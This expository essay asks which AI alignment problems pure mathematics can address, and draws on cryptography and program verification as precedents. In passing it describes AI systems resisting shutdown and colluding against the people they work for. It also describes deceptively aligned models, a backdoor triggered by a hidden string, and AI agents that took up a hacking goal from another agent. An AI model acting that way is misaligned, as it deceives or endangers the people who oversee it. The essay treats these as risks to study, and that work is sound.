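# Which AI alignment problems are tractable for pure mathematics

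## What alignment asks for and what a theorem can supply

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Aaronson (2026), announcing a class on alignment theory in *My new course at UT Austin*, attributes the difficulty to the gap between what people said and what they want, or would want on reflection.

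Most work on alignment is experimental. Researchers train models, probe them for bad behaviour and change the training when they find some. A smaller body of work is mathematical. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists try to state part of the problem precisely enough to prove a result about it. Such a result holds for every case the statement covers, including cases nobody tested. Some parts of alignment can be treated this way, but others are difficult, usually because nobody can yet say what the theorem should be about.

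### How developers train a network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a language model, the output numbers are probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. We write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output on input $x$ when the weights are $\theta$.

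The weights start out random, and so the output starts out as nonsense. Developers then pick a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For a language model the usual loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average over all the examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps: a computer works out the slope of $L$ with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little way downhill,

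$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, computes $wx$, and has one training example, with input 2 and correct output 6. With squared error as the loss, $L = (2w-6)^2$ and the slope is $4(2w-6)$. At $w = 1$ the slope is $-16$, so with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.05$ the first step moves $w$ to 1.8. The second moves it to 2.28, and $w$ then approaches 3. Large language models go through the same procedure with billions of weights or more.

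A model trained to predict text can continue almost any document but isn't yet a useful assistant, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, or takes a series of actions such as editing files and running a program, and a grader assigns a score, called the reward. The grader may be a person, another model or a piece of software. Developers then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$, where $y$ is an output drawn from the model's distribution $\pi_\theta$ and $R(y)$ is its score. In practice this makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so, including outputs that the grader scored wrongly.

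### Why good test results do not settle the matter

Nobody writes down the rule that a trained network follows. Developers know the procedure that produced the weights, and they can observe the network's outputs on the inputs they test. But correct outputs on those inputs don't determine the outputs on others. If a function $f$ gives the right answers at the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then so does $f(x) + c(x-x_1)\cdots(x-x_n)$ for any number $c$, and away from those points the two functions can differ by any amount. Real networks do far better on new inputs than this argument suggests, because training tends to find fairly regular functions, but no existing theory predicts which ones.

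*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for working mathematicians, describes a hypothetical AI tool for proving inequalities. The tool passes every example that its developers held back from training, but then disappoints its users. The held-back examples used the same forms and substitutions as the training examples, so the test measured only how well the tool handled familiar problems.

This problem gets worse as models become more capable. Tennyson Bardwell, a student in Aaronson's class, gives the example of a rule against emotionally upsetting users. A weak model can't reliably upset anyone, so its training may never cover the rule, but a stronger successor may badly need it. A model might also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training and testing but is disposed to behave differently later. If it can distinguish tests from real use, it could do this no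 matter how carefully the testers chose their examples.

### The parts of the problem

"Solve alignment" is too large a request to prove anything about, and it helps to break it up.

Someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, but none exists for most of what people care about. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that its makers intend to benefit users. They leave "benefit" undefined and measure time spent on the platform, so material that leaves people angry or addicted scores well.

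Training also has to produce the specified behaviour, and it can fail to do so even when the specification is right. The inequality tool has a clear specification (return a checkable proof or answer "unknown"), but it still fails on cases with equality or a zero denominator because such cases were rare in its training data.

Alignment also requires checking work that exceeds the judge's own ability. A programmer who approves ten thousand lines of code from a better programmer is partly approving how the code looks, and a model that learns from such approvals learns to produce code that looks right. Scalable oversight refers to methods for addressing this problem. There is some reason for optimism from mathematics, where some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, factoring 391 takes a little searching, but checking that 17 × 23 = 391 takes one multiplication.

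Interpretability, the work of understanding the trained system, is a separate job. At present people rely heavily on the text that models write while reasoning. Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from another AI agent rather than from a human. Investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down.

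Finally, people need to be able to correct the system or switch it off. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept this. But almost any goal seems to give a system a motive to resist, because the system will achieve less of that goal once somebody has switched it off.

Levine instead divides the field into making AI legible, steerable and cooperative. Cooperativeness has no real counterpart in the breakdown above. It concerns whole populations of AIs and people, which can go wrong even when every member passes inspection, for instance if AI agents collude against the people they work for.

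### What a theorem contains

Using a theorem requires looking at its definitions, assumptions and conclusion. All three are easy to see in a small theorem about testing.

Take a network, a probability distribution $D$ over inputs, and a rule that labels each output as acceptable or as a failure. Let $p$ be the probability of a failure on an input drawn from $D$. Assume that testers draw $n$ inputs independently from $D$, and that the network behaves in use as it does in the test. The probability that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If $p$ were larger than $3/n$, this probability would be below $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%.

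The proof takes one line and is beyond dispute, so all the doubt is about how well the theorem fits a real system. The labelling rule assumes a judge who can recognise a failure, and there is no such judge when the work is beyond human ability. The distribution $D$ has to match what users will type next year. Deceptive alignment would violate the assumption of equal behaviour. Even if all the assumptions hold, a failure rate of 0.03% allows 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

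This is an average-case result, which concerns typical instances from a stated distribution, whereas a worst-case result covers every instance. For example, the simplest version of quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps on a shuffled list of $n$ items, but on the order of $n^2$ steps on a list that is already in order.

For alignment, the difference between worst-case and average-case behavior can be enormous. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains one particular string of 128 random bits. A random guess at the string succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, so random testing will almost certainly miss the problem, and the model's average-case behavior is nearly perfect. But an attacker who knows the string can trigger the failure every time. A guarantee is a theorem that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions, and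 a worst-case guarantee would rule this failure out. For a large network, however, the claim to be proved is often false, because some strange input usually does break the network, and even a true claim may be hopeless to prove. Average-case guarantees are easier to obtain, but somebody has to justify the input distribution they assume.

Mathematical work on alignment can fail because nobody finds a proof, or because the proof doesn't apply to the real system. The second failure happens when a definition misses what people meant or an assumption doesn't hold. The inequality tool can fail this way too, by returning a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. Such a mismatch is harder to notice than a missing proof, and can go undetected for years, because the mathematics is correct.

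### AI mathematics as of December 2026

Until recently, a mathematician choosing a problem would have worried mainly about failing to find a proof, but AI has changed that very quickly. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, recalls that mathematicians laughed at ChatGPT's answers when it came out in November 2022. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own unpublished research, and an agent from Google DeepMind solved six. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still judged that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

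On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, posted the next day, Aaronson reports that a single internal model had tried about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, with about three hours of heavy computing per solution. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$, for a large constant $p$. The conjecture is that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method that always worked would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that most experts believe have none. This is a worst-case statement, so typical systems of this kind might still be easy. The proof came with a version in Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist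 who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the written version impossible to read without AI help.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

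Many problems remain out of reach. Around nine in ten of OpenAI's attempts failed, and the successes did not include P ≠ NP, the most famous question in theoretical computer science. AI has also disproved an assumption that many older theorems relied on. In late October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that a basic logic problem called 3SAT takes exponential time to solve. The deductions in those theorems are still valid, but their conclusions now need other support.

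### What "tractable" means when proofs are cheap

A problem used to count as tractable if people with the right training could expect to prove something about it within a few years. If a few hours of computing now has a fair chance of settling a question that defeated a whole research community, then attempting a well-posed question takes little effort. The main obstacle is now often finding a statement worth proving, one whose definitions people accept and whose truth would bear on a real system.

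The one-in-ten success rate is a poor guide to success in alignment, because OpenAI's model was working on longstanding open problems whose definitions mathematicians had spent decades getting right. Little of that work has been done for alignment. Aaronson says the subject has no textbook and no canonical core of nontrivial theorems, so he teaches his class on it as a discussion seminar. Some areas do have theorems, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and goal-directed systems), but people disagree about whether those theorems apply to the networks that companies build.

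The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof against four criteria: that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and no other, and that independent checkers accept the proof. Computers did nearly all the work on the last three, but the first required human judgment. Experts had already vetted a version of the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whereas no library holds a vetted statement of "this model will accept correction".

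Translating a statement from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one often goes wrong, even when the statement is clear. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all of the translations compiled, but only about 57 to 62% kept the original meaning. For example, "for every attack there is a defence" and "there is a defence that works against every attack" use almost the same words, but the second is a far stronger claim. Lean will certify a proof of the weaker claim even if the user needed the stronger one. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, but they can only be faithful to an intention that somebody has expressed.

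Some mathematicians think the rush to solve problems misses the purpose of mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint declaration (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). In the text, posted by Tao, one of the signatories, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Solving a famous problem used to mark progress because whoever solved it had almost certainly understood something new, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. If a solution comes without that understanding, it no longer marks the same progress.

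In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

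How much the medallists' complaint matters for alignment depends on what the theorem is for. A proof that no human has read may be good enough to guarantee something about one particular system, as long as people have understood the statement and checked the assumptions. But engineers who want to use the theorem to design the next system need to know which assumption is crucial and what happens when it holds only approximately, and 17 million lines of Lean don't help much with that.

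## Cryptography: how pure mathematics came to protect communication

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English number theorist G. H. Hardy took comfort in the uselessness of his subject. He wrote that nobody had found a military purpose for number theory, and he doubted that anyone would for many years. Armies and online shops now use number theory to encrypt their messages.

Cryptography, the study of communication in the presence of an enemy, is probably the best precedent for using pure mathematics to help with alignment. It began with the vague goal of keeping information secret, which mathematicians turned into statements they could prove things about. But theorems were only part of what made communication secure, and some of them helped attackers.

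### Public keys and RSA

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. An army could deliver keys by courier, but this was impractical for a shop with many customers. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that nobody needed to share a secret in advance. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis couldn't find a mathematical function that would do this. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks, who had trained in number theory, heard about the problem and found one in an evening. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997. By then the method was famous as RSA, after the initials of Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who had found it independently at MIT in 1977.

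RSA works with remainders: $a \bmod n$ is what is left over when $n$ divides $a$. The receiver picks two primes, say $p = 61$ and $q = 53$, and multiplies them to get $n = 3233$. She also computes $\varphi(n) = (p-1)(q-1) = 3120$, which counts the numbers below $n$ that share no factor with $n$. Next she picks an exponent that shares no factor with 3120, say $e = 17$. Euclid's algorithm then gives her a partner for it, $d = 2753$, with the property that

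$$17 \times 2753 = 46801 = 15 \times 3120 + 1.$$

She publishes $n$ and $e$ and keeps the rest secret. Someone who wants to send her the number 65 computes $65^{17} \bmod 3233 = 2790$ and sends 2790. She computes $2790^{2753} \bmod 3233$ and gets 65 back.

The second power undoes the first because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763: if $m$ and $n$ share no factor, then $m^{\varphi(n)}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $n$. To prove it, list the $\varphi(n)$ numbers below $n$ that share no factor with $n$, and multiply each of them by $m$. The remainders are the same list in a different order. So the product of the list equals $m^{\varphi(n)}$ times itself, and cancelling the product leaves $m^{\varphi(n)} \equiv 1$. For the keys above,

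$$(m^{17})^{2753} = m^{1 + 15 \times 3120} = m \cdot (m^{3120})^{15} \equiv m \pmod{3233}.$$

(Messages that do share a factor with $n$ also decrypt correctly, by a slightly longer argument.)

Euler's theorem guarantees that the receiver can read the message, but it doesn't prevent others from reading it. An eavesdropper who splits 3233 into 61 × 53 can compute 3120 and then $d$, exactly as the receiver did. Real keys use an $n$ of more than 600 digits, in the hope that nobody can factor it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or that breaking RSA requires factoring. Early estimates of the difficulty were also far too high. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a 129-digit challenge number would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers factored it in 1994.

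### What counts as secret

RSA in this simple form has a flaw that an eavesdropper can exploit without factoring. If she knows that the message is either "buy" or "sell", she can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the encrypted message she intercepted.

Is a system secure if it permits this? In the 1970s the question had no agreed answer. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, supplied one in 1982, in the form of a game. An adversary sees the public key and chooses two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$. A referee flips a coin to get a bit $b$, encrypts $m_b$ and hands over the result. The adversary then guesses $b$. The encryption is secure if, for every adversary with a realistic amount of computing time,

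$$\left| \Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac12 \right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer. Goldwasser and Micali showed that this captures a more intuitive idea: whatever someone can efficiently work out about a message from its encryption, they could have worked out without it.

Simple RSA fails the test, and so does any public-key system that always encrypts a given message the same way. Goldwasser and Micali therefore built a system that uses fresh randomness for each encryption. To send a 0, the sender transmits the square of a random number mod $n$. To send a 1, the sender transmits a number that isn't a square mod $n$ but looks like one to anybody who doesn't know the factors of $n$. They proved by reduction that an adversary who won the game noticeably more than half the time would provide a fast way to tell the two sorts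 of number apart. Number theorists had studied that problem since Gauss without finding a fast method.

The definition contains no deep mathematics, but it was as important as any theorem in the field. Before it, the main evidence for a system's security was that clever people had failed to break it, and they might all have been pursuing the wrong goal. The definition made "this system is secure" a claim that a proof could support and a counterexample could refute. It also let people disagree precisely about what security should mean.

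They soon needed it, because the first definition was too weak. It covers an adversary who listens but not one who interferes. With the toy keys above, an attacker who intercepts 2790 can multiply it by $2^{17}$ and take the remainder, 3017, which is a valid encryption of 130. The attacker has doubled somebody's bid without learning what it was. Around 1990 cryptographers strengthened the game by letting the adversary request decryptions of any message except the one under attack. This change, which some thought paranoid, proved justified in 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers could get similar help from web servers of the time. The servers' error messages revealed whether an altered message had decrypted to something in the right format.

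### Elliptic curves and lattices

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Number theorists had studied these curves for generations, mostly to find out which of the equations have solutions in fractions. They add two points on a curve by drawing the line through them, finding the third point where it meets the curve, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis. Adding $k$ copies of a point $P$ gives the point $kP$.

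In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently noticed that adding a point $P$ on an elliptic curve to itself $k$ times is easy to compute but hard to reverse if the coordinates are remainders mod a large prime. Repeated doubling gets from $P$ to $kP$ in a few hundred additions, even when $k$ has 77 digits. Recovering $k$ from $P$ and $kP$, the discrete logarithm problem, takes about $2^{128}$ steps at that size by the standard method. RSA needs keys roughly twelve times as long for comparable protection, which is why phones and web browsers moved to elliptic curves.

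In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would solve both factoring and discrete logarithms quickly on a quantum computer. Nobody has built one large enough, but estimates of the size required keep falling. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with 20,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Governments therefore want to replace cryptosystems based on these two problems, and the leading replacements come from the theory of lattices.

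A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of a few given vectors. Different sets of vectors can generate the same lattice, and short vectors usually make it easier to recognize. The vectors $(5, 8)$ and $(8, 13)$ generate every point with whole-number coordinates, just as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ do, but this is harder to see. In two dimensions, a method that goes back to Lagrange and Gauss recovers the short vectors. In several hundred dimensions, finding the shortest vector seems extremely hard.

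Lattices were first used in cryptography to break encryption systems. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a fast method for finding fairly short vectors in a lattice, which they used to factor polynomials. Others soon used it to break the knapsack systems, an early rival of RSA, because a private key or message in those systems corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice that anyone can write down.

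Lattices became useful for defence in 1996, when Miklós Ajtai proved a link between worst-case and average-case hardness. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, because users generate their keys at random and a problem whose hard instances are rare would leave most keys weak. Half of all numbers are even, for example, and so have an obvious factor, which is why RSA users have to choose numbers of a special form and assume that those are hard to factor. Ajtai showed how to generate random lattices so that anyone who could find short vectors in a reasonable share of them could also find approximately short vectors in *every* lattice of a somewhat smaller dimension. So if the second problem is hard for even some lattices, the first is hard for almost all random keys.

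Oded Regev turned this into practical encryption in 2005. The receiver publishes a random table of numbers $A$ and the list $b = As + e \bmod q$, where $s$ is secret and $e$ is a list of small random errors. School algebra would recover $s$ if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra adds errors together until they hide the answer. Regev proved that a method for recovering $s$ in typical cases would yield a quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice.

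In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first three standards designed to resist quantum computers, and two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices. Chrome and Safari already support ML-KEM, and it appears in the designs of Signal and iMessage (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). But the designers gave up some theoretical support for security to make the standards faster. The standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes the keys smaller. Their key sizes are based on estimates of how much computation known attacks require, because the bounds in the worst-case proofs are too loose to be useful for keys of practical size.

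### Mathematics on the attackers' side

SIDH, which Luca De Feo and David Jao proposed in 2011, was another candidate for protecting communication against quantum computers. It used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that respect the addition of points. Two people start from the same public curve, each follows a secret chain of isogenies, and they swap the curves they reach. Each then repeats their secret steps from the other's curve, and both arrive at the same final curve. To make this repetition possible, each person also has to reveal where their secret map sends certain points.

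This extra information looked harmless for eleven years, until Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used it to recover the secret in July 2022. Their main tool was a theorem from Ernst Kani's 1997 paper on counting certain curves. Roughly, the theorem gives the conditions under which a two-dimensional object glued together from two elliptic curves will map to another pair of elliptic curves, which hardly ever happens by accident. The attacker guesses a small piece of the secret, builds the glued object and checks whether it maps to a pair of curves. If it does, the guess was right. The attack broke SIKE, the version of SIDH that NIST was considering as a standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

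Kani's paper was already available when SIDH was proposed. The attack disproved the assumption that SIDH's extra points gave nothing away. It did not solve the harder problem that people usually gave as the basis for SIDH, finding an isogeny between two given curves. Wesolowski (2026), in *The supersingular isogeny problem in time and memory p^{1/3+o(1)}*, has since made that problem easier, but the time and memory needed still grow exponentially with the key length. Cryptographers now also use Kani's theorem to make isogeny-based signatures faster.

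HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review in a later NIST contest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management. Earlier work had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but hadn't settled whether anyone could find it. One AI agent rejected the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$.

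The attack effectively halves the key strength. Doubling the key length would restore the lost security, but it would also make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), found it especially concerning that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough combination of well-known tools than anyone had managed before. He thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key encryption, even the old ones, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

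Checking the HAWK attack was easy, because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. The same model also improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. That attack requires far too much computation to run. The model spent a week finding it, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

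### Hardness assumptions in autumn 2026

A security proof in cryptography nearly always shows that a system is secure if a particular problem is hard. In autumn 2026, several of these hardness assumptions came under attack at once.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the difficulty of 3SAT, was refuted first. Anthropic released its own refutation on 27 October, within six hours of OpenAI's. The refutations have had no practical effect so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that one broad class of the new algorithms offers no advantage on general 3SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

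Within days, others had built on these methods to solve the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves in subexponential time, and people announced on social media that elliptic-curve signatures were broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), Kanno worked through the latest of these papers for the widely used curve P-256. A single stage of the new procedure would take far more computation than the entire old attack, so he saw no reason to revise the curve's estimated strength.

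In November Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for structured lattices that runs in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is much faster than exponential. Here $n$ is the size of each structured block, and the number of blocks stays fixed. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break the smallest standard keys. The speed-up appears as $n$ grows, but the standards fix $n$ at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

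The most serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. They are withholding their methods and don't name the affected cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company that had been briefed, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

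So the two best-known applications of number theory may soon become obsolete, after roughly five and four decades respectively. None of the security proofs turned out to be wrong. Because each proof states its assumption, engineers can tell which systems depend on a weakened assumption and what to replace them with. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery can't break them all. Some researchers prefer to avoid such assumptions where they can. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the new scrutiny from AI as one reason to avoid cryptography in their interactive proofs, which are protocols for checking the work of a more powerful machine.

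### Why the subject suited mathematics

Cryptographers design the objects they study. RSA, for example, is exactly the function in its definition. If a system is too messy to analyse, its designers can discard it and build a cleaner one. A biologist can't do that with a cell, and nobody has yet done so with a large neural network.

Security definitions in cryptography also specify the adversary. In Goldwasser and Micali's game, the adversary may run any algorithm within a limit on computing time, so a proof covers strategies that nobody has thought of. The rules of the game define what counts as winning. The proof rests on a short, public assumption such as "factoring is hard", which people with no interest in the particular system can try to disprove. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that such testing strengthens the field.

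Even under these conditions, a theorem covers only what the model describes. A simple program that raises a number to the power $d = 2753$ works through the binary digits of $d$, 101011000001, squaring once for each digit and multiplying once more for each 1. The extra multiplications take time and electricity, so someone who measures the machine closely enough can work out $d$, the private key. Paul Kocher published the first attack of this kind in 1996, and in 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a key from a web server by timing its replies over a network.

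These leaks are called side channels. They don't contradict any theorem, because the adversary in the definition sees encrypted messages but can't measure running time. Programmers now write code whose running time doesn't depend on the secret, and theorists have added some leakage to their models, though they still have to specify which leaks each model covers. Programming mistakes can also make a provably secure scheme insecure in practice, and ruling them out is a task for program verification.

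### How much the precedent proves

Hardy's mistake is weak evidence that pure mathematics tends to become useful, or that mathematicians who want to help with alignment can follow their taste and wait. People tell this story because number theory succeeded. Most of the theorems that mathematicians proved in Euler's century, or in Hardy's, have never had a practical use, and Hardy's own most famous results play no part in encryption. Cryptographers have also tried other parts of algebra with less luck. Around 2000 they proposed several systems based on braid groups, which describe the ways of tangling strands, and attackers broke the main ones within a few years.

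The delays are also discouraging. More than two hundred years passed between Euler's theorem and its use in RSA, and twenty-five between Kani's theorem and its use in breaking SIDH. AI might shorten such delays considerably, since the HAWK attack consisted largely of noticing that existing tools fitted a problem. But in that case somebody had already defined what it would mean to break HAWK.

At GCHQ, Ellis had already described what the function had to do, clearly enough that someone new to the problem could recognise a solution. Cocks started from that description rather than looking for a use for number theory, and the mathematics he needed was two centuries old. This order of events only weakly supports funding pure mathematics in general as a contribution to alignment, and is a much better argument for paying people to specify alignment problems as clearly as Ellis specified his.

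## Program verification: how logic came to guarantee software

A security proof in cryptography covers a scheme on paper, not the program that implements it. Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked deductions, that a program or a model of one meets its specification. Like cryptography, it turned an informal judgement ("this program works") into a mathematical claim. It is a closer precedent for alignment than cryptography in one respect, because verifiers often have to work on large programs that other people wrote without proof in mind.

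### Hoare's rules

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, published the basic method in 1969, building on Robert Floyd's work on flowcharts. He wrote

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

for the claim that if $P$ is true before the command $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ is true afterwards. $P$ is the precondition and $Q$ the postcondition. Hoare gave a rule for each kind of command. For an assignment the rule works backwards: whatever should be true of $x$ afterwards must already be true of its new value. For example,

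$$\{x + 1 \le 10\}\;\; x := x+1 \;\; \{x \le 10\}.$$

To join two commands, one proves that the first leaves behind the condition that the second needs.

Loops are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many times they will run. Hoare's rule for them uses an invariant $I$, a statement that stays true through every pass. If $B$ is the test that keeps the loop going, then

$$\frac{\{I \wedge B\}\; C\; \{I\}}{\{I\}\; \textbf{while } B \textbf{ do } C\; \{I \wedge \neg B\}}$$

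The line means the bottom claim follows from the top one. If one pass preserves $I$, then by induction so does any number of passes. When the loop stops, $I$ is still true and $B$ is false, and the verifier has to choose $I$ so that these two facts imply the result the programmer wanted. The rule doesn't show that the loop stops. To prove that it does, one needs a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and can't fall below zero.

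### Binary search: a sound proof about the wrong machine

Binary search looks for a number $t$ in a sorted list $a$ of $n$ numbers by repeatedly halving the range where $t$ could be.

```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2        (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < t:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > t:  high = mid - 1
    else:                return mid
return "absent"
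```

A good invariant is that if $t$ is in the list, its position lies between `low` and `high`. This is true at the start, when the range is the whole list. If the middle entry is smaller than $t$, every earlier entry is too, because the list is sorted, so moving `low` to `mid + 1` discards only positions where $t$ can't be. The same argument works in reverse when the middle entry is larger than $t$. If the loop ends without finding $t$, then `low` is greater than `high`, the range is empty, and $t$ is not in the list. The loop does end, because `mid` is always in the range and each pass that doesn't find $t$ removes it.

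Jon Bentley gave a proof along these lines in his book *Programming Pearls*. Joshua Bloch, who had heard Bentley lecture on binary search, later wrote the version in Java's standard library. In 2006 Bloch reported that both programs had the same bug, and that Java's had gone unnoticed for about nine years.

A standard Java integer has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 2 billion. Their sum, 3.5 billion, is too large, so the processor in effect subtracts $2^{32}$ and gets −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, and the program crashes when it looks for a list entry at a negative position. The proof relies on `mid` lying between `low` and `high`, which is true for whole numbers but not for 32-bit integers. So the proof was sound, but its model of the machine was wrong. The bug appears only in lists of more than a billion entries, which hardly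 anyone had in the 1980s. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` instead gives 1.75 billion and never overflows.

### Letting the computer find the invariant

Hoare's method requires a person to find the invariants. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general theory of how a computer can find some of them automatically. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can work out exactly what every program will do. But an analyser can compute a set that is guaranteed to include every value the program could produce, though it may also include some that the program couldn't. If nothing in this set is dangerous, the program is safe.

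The simplest analysers keep one interval per variable. For a loop that starts with $i = 0$ and adds 1 while $i < 100$, the intervals after zero, one and two passes are $[0,0]$, $[0,1]$ and $[0,2]$. The analyser skips the remaining passes by widening the interval to "0 or more", then uses the loop's test to narrow it. Since $i$ is at most 99 inside the loop, it is at most 100 after the addition. This proves the invariant $0 \le i \le 100$ without running the program.

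The drawback is false alarms. An analyser that models 32-bit integers finds that `low` and `high` in the original binary search could each be as large as 2.1 billion, and correctly warns that their sum could overflow. But it also warns about the corrected line, because separate intervals don't record that `low` is at most `high`, and so allow an impossible case in which `low` and `high - low` are both near 2.1 billion. An analysis that tracks inequalities between variables avoids this false alarm but takes more computation. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser from the Cousots' group, proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control software for the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors such as overflow or division by zero. Its developers had tuned it to that family of programs until the false alarms went away.

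### Proofs as programs

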